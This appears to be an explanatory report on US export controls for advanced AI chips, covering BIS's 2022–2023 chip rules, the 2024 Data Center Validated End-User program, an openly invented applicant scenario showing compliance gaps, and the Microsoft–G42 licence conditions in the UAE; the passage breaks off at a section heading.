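# Security conditions on foreign data centers as the 2024 US alternative to controls built into AI chips

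## How AI chip exports were controlled before October 2024

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. In 2023 it began to require a license to export the most powerful of these chips to many other countries, including the Gulf states. In 2024 the Commerce Department began to allow the chips into some foreign data centers on condition that the operator met physical, cyber and personnel security requirements. A requirement that an operator must meet to receive controlled chips is a *facility-based condition*. The alternative was an *on-chip mechanism*, a feature of a chip's hardware or firmware that reports on or limits where or how the chip is used. Both kinds of safeguard address a problem that arose from the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. Officials have published some of their reasons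 for relying on facility-based conditions, and outsiders have had to infer the rest.

### Licences and the agency that grants them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR include a list of controlled items, each with a code number and one or more reasons for control. An exporter can usually tell whether a shipment needs a licence by looking up the item and its destination. Some rules also depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do.

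A licence is the government's permission for a transaction involving particular goods, a particular recipient and a particular use. Exports from the United States can need one, and so can reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of user or use within one foreign country). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) interprets in-country transfers broadly. When a commenter asked it to exclude repairs, it replied that sending an item away to a repair shop is a transfer, and so is handing it to another firm for storage. A technician's visit to the authorised user's own site is not a transfer.

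BIS reviews applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. For many items, it announces in advance a presumption of approval or denial, which determines whether the reviewers need a reason to refuse or the applicant has to give them a reason to agree.

US export controls can also apply to chips that never enter the United States. The H100, a data-center chip from the US company NVIDIA and the example used below, is made with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's process, according to a white paper by NVIDIA (2022). BIS covers such goods through its foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, an item made abroad can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A server shipped from Taiwan to Dubai can therefore need a US licence.

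### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first general rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Among the entries it added to the control list, 3A090 covers the chips and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Without 4A090, an exporter could have avoided the chip control by mounting the chip in a server. A commenter later asked BIS to exempt machines holding only one controlled chip, and BIS refused for that reason.

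The new licence requirement applied to China and, by the time of the next rule, to Macau. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous systems, design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and monitor its own citizens. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, made it harder to tell civilian purchases from military ones.

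The first version of 3A090 covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The first condition mattered because developers train large models on many chips that constantly pass results to one another. But it also left an obvious loophole, since a chip with the arithmetic speed of an H100 was not covered if its link ran at 590 gigabytes per second.

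### How BIS measured a chip from October 2023

BIS published its second chip rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote, it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 definition could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside it. The new version of 3A090 has no test of link speed. It rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

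TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size, in binary digits, of the larger input to the multiplication.

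For the main server version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for data in which many of the values are zero. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) notes that speeds are half as high without it, and BIS counts only the speed without it. So the sum runs:

- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
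- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The two results match because the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The H100's predecessor, the A100, does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, according to NVIDIA, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

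A buyer might still get around a per-chip threshold by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, for a density of about 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security then set two tiers:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
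| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Neither tier covered chips with a performance score below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS created a licence exception for data-center chips in the lower tier. An exporter to China had to notify BIS first and wait for an answer, which BIS aimed to give within 25 days. An exporter to a country such as the United Arab Emirates did not have to notify anyone, provided the chips were not for a military user or another barred customer. The dispute over data centers in third countries is therefore mostly about the upper tier.

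### Why the licence requirement spread beyond China

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and BIS used three existing ones to widen the rule. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, including Kazakhstan and the other Central Asian republics. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. From November 2023, sending an upper-tier data-center chip to any country in these groups required a licence, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer US partners.

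The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had placed the Gulf and Central Asian states in those groups for reasons unrelated to AI. It said it applied the chip rule to them to prevent diversion to China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It also cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and running data centers outside China that contained them. It is less clear why BIS used these existing lists instead of drawing up a new one based on diversion risk, though convenience is a reasonable guess.

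BIS reviewed licence applications for Macau and D:5 countries, including China, with a presumption of denial. It reviewed applications for the other newly covered countries with a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case it presumed denial. BIS expected the revised requirements to produce about 200 licence applications a year.

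Exporters also needed a licence to send a controlled chip to a country outside all three groups if they knew the chip was going to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider setting up servers abroad, where Chinese firms could continue training their models.

### Three ways to lose control of a chip

By the end of 2023, exporters needed a licence to send American AI chips to some countries that Washington did not want to cut off. BIS gave official reasons for supplying them in the preamble to the October 2024 rule, the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). It wrote that AI could widen access to health care and education, that the United States was committed to supporting AI development abroad, and that sending advanced chips to data centers with adequate security could have "significant benefits".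 Commercial and diplomatic motives may have mattered as much, but BIS wrote little about them in the preamble.

Even when a licence application carried a presumption of approval, officials worried about what could happen after the chips arrived. The simplest risk was *diversion*, which means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that the US government has not authorised. For example, a company in a third country could order servers for its own data center, receive them lawfully, and then sell some to a buyer in China. The resale would need its own licence, but the people doing it would not apply for one, so BIS would have to find out some other way.

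The law itself had a gap for *remote access*, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. A Chinese developer can rent time on servers in another country, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model, while the chips stay where they were licensed to go. The 2023 headquarters provision covered Chinese companies that acquired chips abroad, but not Chinese customers who rented them from someone else's data center. A commenter had raised this problem after the 2022 rule, noting that the rented machines might even be in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate remote access, and it asked cloud providers how they might identify customers who were building large AI models.

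The remaining danger is theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are stored in one or more files. If an American company runs its best model in a foreign data center, a copy of the weights has to be there, and a dishonest employee or a network intruder could copy them. The thief would then have the model without the expense of training it. This could happen even if no chip left the data center and no Chinese customer ever rented one.

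BIS named diversion and Chinese use of foreign data centers among its reasons for the October 2023 rule. Those reasons did not include theft of model weights, so officials' concern about it in 2024 has to be inferred from what BIS later asked of data center operators. The Federal Register text calls for a cybersecurity plan, a personnel security plan and an account of who can reach the systems, physically or over the network. Such measures protect files at least as much as hardware, but they would also help against the other two dangers, so they don't show which one officials had most in mind.

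### The building or the chip

Safeguards against these risks can be placed in the data center or in the chip itself. A data center operator might agree to restrict who may enter the rooms where the chips are and to monitor those rooms around the clock. BIS gave both as examples of security measures in October 2024, when it created the Data Center Validated End-User program to approve named data centers in advance. The chips in such a data center are ordinary, so their protection depends on the operator's conduct, which the US government checks through the operator's reports and US inspections.

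Limits can also be built into the chips themselves. A manufacturer could, for example, build a group of chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The owner could still train small and medium-sized models on them, but linking many groups together to train a very large one would be impractical. The limit would remain in place whoever owned the chips and wherever they were. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public to propose technical solutions of this sort and offered to consider exempting chips with such limits from the controls.

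## What the October 2024 rule required of a data center

On 2 October 2024, a year after inviting ideas for technical limits on chips, BIS published the Data Center VEU rule, which let foreign data centers obtain chips without any change to the chips themselves. A validated end-user (VEU) is a foreign company that the US government approves in advance so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time. In return for approval, a data center's operator had to meet security requirements, report to BIS twice a year and allow visits by US officials.

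The program extended an older one, under which BIS had approved companies in China and India as validated end-users (VEUs) since 2007. BIS renamed the older program General VEU. It wrote in the Federal Register that the extension was meant to make exports to trusted data centers quick and reliable. Its press release of 30 September, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), also mentions fewer licence applications for industry and high standards of physical and cyber security. BIS did not consult the public first, because US law exempts export control rules from that step.

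The published document has a preamble, in which BIS explains its intentions, and regulatory text, which changes the EAR. The two differ on several points that matter to applicants.

### Eligible countries and goods

A country was eligible if exporters already needed a licence to send upper-tier chips there and it was not in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024), a client guide from the law firm King & Spalding, gives the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam as examples. Group D:5 had 23 members at the time, including China, Russia, Iran and Iraq.

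Malaysia and Singapore were outside the program because local operators had nothing to gain from approval. In 2024, exporters did not need a licence to send chips to local companies there. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added a licence requirement in November 2026 for both countries, and for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. The 2024 program therefore imposed no security duties on operators in these five countries.

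Besides chips, suppliers could ship anything on the control list that needed a licence for the country in question and that a data center needed to run. Nixon Peabody, another law firm, mentions control-list entries for encryption hardware and software. BIS excluded military items in the "600 series", most of which had once been on the US Munitions List, and items that it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. It also kept the EAR's restrictions on particular users and uses in force, so approval did not let an operator use the chips in ways those restrictions covered.

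### The application

The operator could apply directly, or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply on its behalf. The US government could also propose a candidate, which could decline. A failed application created no new licence requirement, and the operator could still seek individual licences.

Supplement no. 8 in the regulatory text lists the required information. The first part, which also applies to General VEU applicants, covers the company's names, addresses, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its relationships with governments and armed forces, the goods it wants, and the street address of each place where it will use them. Someone with authority to bind the company must also sign a statement acknowledging that US rules prohibit diversion and promising that the company will respect the limits on use, keep records and admit US officials to check its compliance.

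The second part is for data centers only and contains the security information. BIS did not sort it by type, but most of it fits under three headings:

- Physical security: the protection at each site that will house the chips, for which BIS gave round-the-clock monitoring and monitoring by a third party as examples, and the rules on which employees may enter.
- Cybersecurity: the rules on employees' "logical" access, meaning access through software or a network; a cybersecurity plan; a plan for logging and monitoring activity; a description of the network and its service providers; and a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to describe the standard set-up it gives its tenants and how it manages their identities and access.
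- Personnel security: a personnel security plan, a training program on export controls, and the company's compliance procedures.

The applicant also had to explain why the data center needed the controlled goods and describe any business with companies on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special licence requirements, or on its list of military end users. In the preamble, BIS extended the requirement to describe such business to companies on several sanctions lists kept by the Treasury and State Departments.

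Applicants also had to submit documents that bear directly on diversion and remote access. One was a list of the data center's current and potential customers, which an applicant could withhold only if a law forbade disclosure or in similarly exceptional circumstances. BIS did not ask who owned those customers. Another was a technology control plan stating how much computing power each intended use required. BIS did not explain what it would do with the figures, but officials could compare later reports with them. If an operator had planned to use a tenth of its chips for outside customers and later reported half, officials would have a reason to ask why.

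The third is a plan for managing supply chain risks. In the preamble, BIS asked for a plan to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but in supplement no. 8 it asked for one that would keep all Chinese equipment out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Read literally, the supplement's wording covers cooling pumps as well as network switches. BIS may have decided that this was too broad, since in January 2025 it limited the requirement to specified kinds of equipment.

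The cybersecurity requirement was similarly unspecific. The preamble said the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with "relevant NIST standards". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that publishes guidance on computer security. BIS did not say which standards were relevant, and in supplement no. 8 it asked only for a "cybersecurity plan". An applicant therefore had to describe its defences without knowing what level of security would be good enough.

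### The host government's assurance

BIS also wrote in the preamble that reviewers would consider whether the data center's host country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A company that wanted approval would need its national government to contact the Commerce and State Departments. That is the host government when a Gulf company builds at home, but when an American cloud company builds in the Gulf, the reference to its national government makes little sense unless BIS meant the host government.

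It is unclear how firmly the rule required assurances from the host government. BIS wrote in its announcement that the program "may include" them, while King & Spalding told clients that the host country must provide them. The regulatory text does not require them, although reviewers had to consider the country's own export controls and its support for multilateral export control agreements. An application without an assurance would probably still have failed in practice.

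BIS did not publish a sample assurance for foreign governments either. A government could have promised to enforce its own laws against smuggling, to let American inspectors into the country, or to keep its own security services away from the machines. BIS did not indicate in the Federal Register text which of these very different commitments Washington would have accepted.

### Review by four departments

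The application went to the End-User Review Committee (ERC), made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and chaired by Commerce. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve an applicant, so any one department can block it. Removing an operator that has already been approved takes a majority, or three of the four departments. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it can in a dispute over an ordinary licence.

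The committee has 30 calendar days to decide, counted from the day all its members receive the complete application. The count stops whenever the committee is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. The application was so long that questions were almost certain, so an operator could learn little from the deadline about when to expect its chips.

The committee considers the company's record on US export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, its plans for future technology, and its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources. It also considers whether officials should visit the site before approval. BIS set no weights or minimum scores for these criteria, which left the committee wide discretion.

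### The approval letter and its conditions

If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter that granted VEU status, listed the permitted goods and set out the operator's conditions. BIS wrote that it would tailor the conditions to the national security and foreign policy risks of each case. It gave five examples of what an operator might have to do:

- put physical and logical security requirements into effect
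- deny access to people who work for entities or countries of concern
- deny access to anyone working for, or on behalf of, a party on the Entity List
- allow US officials to inspect the site as necessary to check compliance
- refrain from supplying computing power above "prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern

BIS did not define "entity of concern" or explain whether "access" in the second and third examples meant entering the building, administering the machines or renting time on them. Presumably the letters would have settled these points.

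The fifth condition addressed a gap in the general rules on remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An approved operator whose letter contained this condition could lose its status for renting computing power to Chinese customers whom a data center outside the program could lawfully serve.

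BIS gave no figure for the threshold in 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS set a limit two years later, in a general rule, of 12 million TPP added up across a data center or several linked ones. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. There is no good reason to assume a letter written in 2024 would have used a similar number.

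BIS publishes only part of each approval. The EAR's public list shows the company, the eligible goods and the address, which a supplier needs to check that a shipment qualifies. The list printed with the October 2024 rule contained only General VEUs, such as Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an, China. Nixon Peabody noted on the day of publication that BIS had not yet named any data center.

BIS wrote in its announcement that a data center could begin receiving goods once it appeared on the list, but the law firm Nixon Peabody advised that a company could rely on its approval letter before then. The firm noted that BIS had recently confirmed this for a General VEU whose listing was late.

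### Shipping and moving the chips

Before its first shipment, a supplier had to have the operator certify how the operator would use the goods and that it would comply with the program, repeating the promises in the application's signed statement. The supplier also had to give the operator written notice of each shipment's contents, on a schedule the two had agreed, and both had to keep the notices. These records would help investigators trace a delivery later but would not alert anyone when a server left the building.

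BIS set no general limit on how many chips an approved site could receive and no general expiry date for approvals, though it could impose either in an approval letter. Without such a condition, one committee decision could cover several generations of hardware, if the goods fell within the approved entries.

Once the chips arrived, the operator could use them only at its own facility in the approved country. It could move them within that country only to another of its own sites that BIS had authorized. Sending them to a different country required separate permission, even if the same company ran an approved data center there.

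These limits were tighter than those for General VEUs, which could transfer goods within a country and use facilities they effectively controlled but did not own. For data centers, BIS wrote only "the end user's own facility". Many cloud companies rent space in someone else's building, and BIS did not explain in the rule whether rented space would count.

Even for a routine repair, an approved operator in Riyadh could not send a server to an outside workshop across the city without further authorisation, because BIS counts such a trip as an in-country transfer. The operator could have the technician come to the data center instead.

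### Reports, visits and loss of approval

An approved operator had to report to BIS twice a year. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, and the one for July to December on 15 January. According to the Federal Register text, each report had to include, as appropriate:

- a record of the current inventory of eligible goods received
- the dates of receipt and who received them
- a description of how the operator was using its computing power
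- a list of current customers, with a description of what each used

Companies that shipped goods to the data center from a third country had to report on the same dates. They gave the quantity, value and control number of the goods, and the name and address of the recipient. BIS could compare these figures with the operator's. If a supplier in Taiwan reported 1,000 servers and the operator reported 800, BIS would know that 200 were unaccounted for. Companies shipping directly from the United States also had to keep records, but they did not have to file these reports.

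The rule did not require the operator's report to cover security incidents. The applicant had to have a plan for reporting them, but the rule did not specify how serious an incident had to be, how soon the operator had to report it, or to whom. The rule also did not require the chips' serial numbers. BIS could have added requirements on both points in a letter.

US officials could check the reports against the operator's records, which BIS wrote that it would review periodically. The operator had to allow these reviews on its premises if asked. The signed statement in the application also committed the company to on-site reviews of its compliance with all the conditions of its approval, so officials could inspect locks, server racks and access logs as well as paperwork. BIS set no minimum number of visits and did not say whether it would announce them.

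The information in the application remained binding after approval as a continuing statement of fact, so an operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change, such as a new owner. BIS let the operator judge, at least initially, what counted as material.

The US government could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. That would stop further deliveries under the program, but the rule contains no procedure for recovering chips the operator already had. Since these were ordinary chips, officials could not disable them remotely either. The threat of revocation would therefore deter an operator that expected to keep buying more than one that already had all the hardware it wanted, though the latter could still face penalties for violating the EAR.

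The conditions could also end without any misconduct. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip in that country, the operator would no longer have to follow the conditions attached to those chips, but it would remain responsible for earlier violations.

### What BIS left open

BIS did not require any particular feature in the chips, so an operator could satisfy every clause with the same hardware that a data center in Texas would buy. The operator did not have to show by technical means where the chips were, and the supplier did not have to limit what the chips could do. In January 2025 BIS amended *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* to ask one class of applicant how it could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested using timing signals to nearby secure servers.

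The 2024 rule also contained very few measurable standards, and most of its firm numbers were deadlines. BIS set no minimum for guards or cameras, no period for keeping access logs, no standard for background checks, and no required level of resistance to a skilled intruder. Applicants could have submitted very different security plans without being able to tell from the published text which were adequate.

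There is a case for BIS's stated policy of tailoring conditions to risk, since a data center that rents chips to hundreds of tenants faces different dangers from one that serves a single laboratory. But outsiders could not judge whether the conditions in a letter were strict or whether BIS treated similar companies alike. BIS knew the program was incomplete and announced that it was developing further regulation and guidance, but it invited companies to apply at once.

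BIS expected few data centers to apply. In a section on paperwork in the Federal Register text, it estimated that the rule would result in ten applications, but did not give a period or explain its method. It had expected about 200 a year under the 2023 chip controls, so officials may have had only a handful of large operators in mind for this rule. With so few, individually written letters and repeated visits would have been manageable.

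The same section estimates that a submission takes 29.4 minutes to prepare. BIS took this figure from a standing estimate that covers licence applications and other filings, and half an hour is too little time to write a cybersecurity plan, a personnel plan and a customer list. The figure of ten is not very reliable either.

In July 2026, eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part of the online text of federal regulations, still listed the VEU section and its supplements, so the program lasted longer than the 2025 additions might suggest.

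### An invented applicant

Suppose a company called Marsa Cloud wants 10,000 H100s for a new data center in Abu Dhabi. The example is invented and assumes that the October 2024 rule stays unchanged.

Marsa applies in November and discloses that a state investment fund owns 40 percent of its shares. Its customer list includes an oil company, two banks and a software firm registered in Singapore. According to its technology control plan, Marsa will use 8,000 chips for the oil company, the banks and its own Arabic language model, and will rent out the remaining 2,000. The government of the United Arab Emirates gives the US government an assurance.

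All four departments receive the complete application on 1 December. After 12 days, the Defense Department's representative asks about the Singapore firm, which stops the count. Marsa takes 40 days to reply, correctly, that the firm's director lives in Singapore. The committee uses its remaining 18 days and approves the application on 9 February, 70 days after the review began. Nobody has found out that the firm belongs, through a holding company, to an AI developer in Beijing.

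The approval letter requires guards, access logs and staff checks. It also bars Marsa from supplying any Chinese-owned group with more computing power than 500 H100s provide (a TPP of about 7.9 million). Marsa signs its certification, and in March a manufacturer in Taiwan ships it 1,000 servers with eight chips each.

Both companies report by 15 July. The manufacturer lists 1,000 servers shipped and Marsa lists 1,000 received, so BIS can be fairly confident that the servers arrived. Marsa also reports that the Singapore firm is renting 400 chips, which is within the limit even if officials learn who owns the firm.

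The manufacturer delivers the last 250 servers in September, and then three things go wrong. In October a manager at Marsa sells 64 servers, holding 512 chips, to a broker who sends them to China. That same month a second Singapore firm, with the same Beijing owner as the first, rents another 400 chips. The owner now controls 800 chips, well above the limit. In November a night technician copies the weights of Marsa's language model onto a portable drive.

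The second report is due on 15 January. The manager prepares it and enters 1,250 servers, the number that Marsa has received since March. Here is what each duty would and would not reveal by then:

| Duty | What officials could learn | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer's report | 250 more servers went to Abu Dhabi | Where any server went after delivery |
| Marsa's inventory | A shortage, if Marsa reports it honestly | The 64 missing servers, because the manager's total matches the deliveries |
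| Customer list | Two Singapore firms each rent 400 chips | Their common owner, unless someone traces it |
| Description of computing use | The share of chips that Marsa rents out | What the tenants are training, if Marsa does not know |
| Incident plan | The theft of the weights, if Marsa detects and reports it | A copy that Marsa's logs do not record |
| On-site review | Missing servers, if inspectors count them | Anything that happens after the inspectors leave |

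Officials are most likely to discover the breach of the rental limit through the customer list. Someone might look up the owners of two new tenants from the same country that rent the same number of chips. The theft of the weights is harder to detect because the technician was allowed in the building and no hardware is missing.

Anyone who checked the site would easily notice that servers were missing, but only Marsa's staff and visiting officials can check. The manufacturer's figures cover the servers only as far as the loading dock. If the first inspectors arrive in April, the chips will have been gone for six months by the time they count the racks.

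## Security conditions attached to individual export licences

BIS can also write security conditions into an ordinary export licence. It did so for a Microsoft data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) around the time it created the Data Center VEU program. The large approvals for Gulf companies in 2025 were also licences.

A licence belongs to the exporter that applied for it and covers only a stated quantity of goods, whereas a VEU approval belongs to the data center's operator. If the operator wants more chips later, an exporter has to apply for another licence, and officials can change the terms. This flexibility helps officials, but the operator may have to spend heavily on a building before it knows whether it will get the chips to fill it.

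The conditions bind the exporter first. A chipmaker selling to a foreign operator has to get promises from that operator and is responsible to BIS for whether they are kept. The conditions on Microsoft's UAE licence were relatively simple to enforce because Microsoft was both exporter and operator, and it is an American company that US authorities can easily penalise.

BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders usually learn of a condition only when a company discloses it or someone familiar with the licence talks to a reporter.

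### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleges that G42 had relationships with the telecoms company Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with companies that supported the Chinese military. G42 categorically denied the allegations, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

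Three months later Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The Biden administration had largely orchestrated the deal, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. White House aides had asked technology executives in 2023 how to draw foreign firms closer to the United States, and Raimondo had travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security.

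The security terms were in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, was a contract between Microsoft and G42. Both governments advised on the text, and each company gave assurances to its own government, but the governments did not sign an agreement with each other. The contract was therefore a weaker diplomatic commitment than the host-government assurance that BIS asked for in the VEU program six months later.

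Microsoft and G42 did not publish their agreement. According to The New York Times, G42 promised to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, to seek permission before sharing its technology with other governments or armed forces, and not to use Microsoft's technology for surveillance. Microsoft could audit how G42 used that technology. *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*, a May 2024 Reuters report by Nellis, adds that G42 would verify its customers' identities and would not let Chinese firms train AI models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts.

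Enforcement fell first to Microsoft, a private company that had just bought a stake in G42, the firm it was supposed to police. Microsoft stood to gain from G42's growth, which is a reason to doubt that it would audit G42 strictly. But it also needed future export licences, and a scandal at G42 would have put them at risk.

G42 had started to cut its Chinese ties before the deal. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reports that it divested from Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, in February 2024. But Axios' later *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the investments had gone to a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, whose private investment firm is G42's parent company. Removing Huawei's equipment was a more substantial step because an inspector can check whether the equipment is gone.

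Raimondo said that the April agreement did not authorise the transfer of chips or AI models to G42. Those transfers were left to a second phase, which might include model weights and would need the Commerce Department's approval. Smith told Reuters that the companies had not decided how to protect the weights. Software could not keep them encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought that promising technical solutions were at least a year away. Microsoft was instead considering a "vault within a vault", which would keep the chips and weights in a separate part of the data center that few people could enter.

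Smith is one of the few people involved who have connected physical security to the immaturity of a technical alternative. But he was explaining Microsoft's reasoning, which concerned the theft of model weights, not the diversion of chips. Officials may have reasoned the same way, but their public remarks about the deal do not mention hardware safeguards.

### The dispute in Congress

Gallagher's request was the toughest position any member of Congress took in this dispute. An Entity List designation would have made a partnership with Microsoft much harder.

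Two other Republican chairmen accepted that the deal might go ahead but wanted more information and stronger safeguards. In May 2024 Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained to Reuters that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before any technology went to the company. For the deal's second phase, they wanted a briefing beforehand and "significantly more robust national security guard rails". They noted that the UAE's president had recently visited Beijing and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

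There is a case that no condition could ever make G42 safe. None of the three argued this, although their concerns lead towards it. A rule about who may enter a building works only if the people running the building want to enforce it. If G42's leaders had secretly favoured Beijing, they would have been well placed to evade the rules on staff and customers. A more detailed agreement would not fully solve that problem, although an American operator on the site would help.

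The administration mostly replied that the deal weakened China's position. "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp," Raimondo said of companies working on emerging technology. She added that officials had briefed her extensively and that she was comfortable with the agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

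These documented reasons concern G42's allegiance more than its security measures. They imply that a refusal would have left a rich and ambitious company buying from Huawei, outside American supervision. That is plausible, but it doesn't provide the evidence McCaul and Moolenaar wanted about G42's current ties. According to The New York Times, some US officials believed that the pressure on G42 had worked but still worried about less visible links to China.

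Microsoft consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement, and says it changed the text in response. Smith said Washington naturally wanted "a trusted US company" to guard the technology. But a US cybersecurity review board had just sharply criticised Microsoft over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained data from senior officials.

### What the Microsoft licence required

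In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated data center in the UAE. One source said the approval came in September. If so, BIS granted the licence shortly before it published the Data Center VEU rule on 2 October, and in the same month that the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

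Two sources told Axios that Microsoft had to deny facility access to personnel from the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5 and to people on the Entity List. The ban covered the Chinese government, anyone physically in China, and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. A third source said it also covered people under Treasury Department sanctions. The licence also prohibited using the site or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

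"Access" almost certainly included access over a network, because someone in China cannot physically enter a building in the UAE. The treatment of Chinese citizens living elsewhere is less clear. The sources described people by location and employer, so a Chinese engineer who lived in Abu Dhabi and worked for a French company might have been allowed access.

The sources also mentioned restrictions only on training. A Chinese customer might therefore have been free to run an already trained model on the same chips, unless an unreported clause in the licence restricted that too.

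These terms resemble the example conditions in BIS's VEU rule. BIS may have modelled the program on the licence or drafted both from the same internal list. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

The leaked terms were certainly incomplete. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that its licences had come with strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, and that it had been one of the few companies to obtain such licences under Biden. It did not describe the conditions, but it did give quantities:

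| Licences | Computing power, in A100 equivalents | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under the Biden administration | 21,500 | A100, H100 and H200 |
| September 2025, under the Trump administration | 60,400 | GB300 |

Microsoft gave these figures as the number of A100s that would provide the same computing power, not as the number of chips. It didn't explain the conversion, but if it used total processing performance, one H100 is worth about 3.2 A100s. In that case, 21,500 A100 equivalents could be as few as 6,800 H100s, and a mixture of the three chips would number between 6,800 and 21,500. An inspector would need the actual number of chips to check that none were missing.

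The second batch was 2.8 times as large as the first. Microsoft wrote that the second batch came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but again did not say what had changed.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

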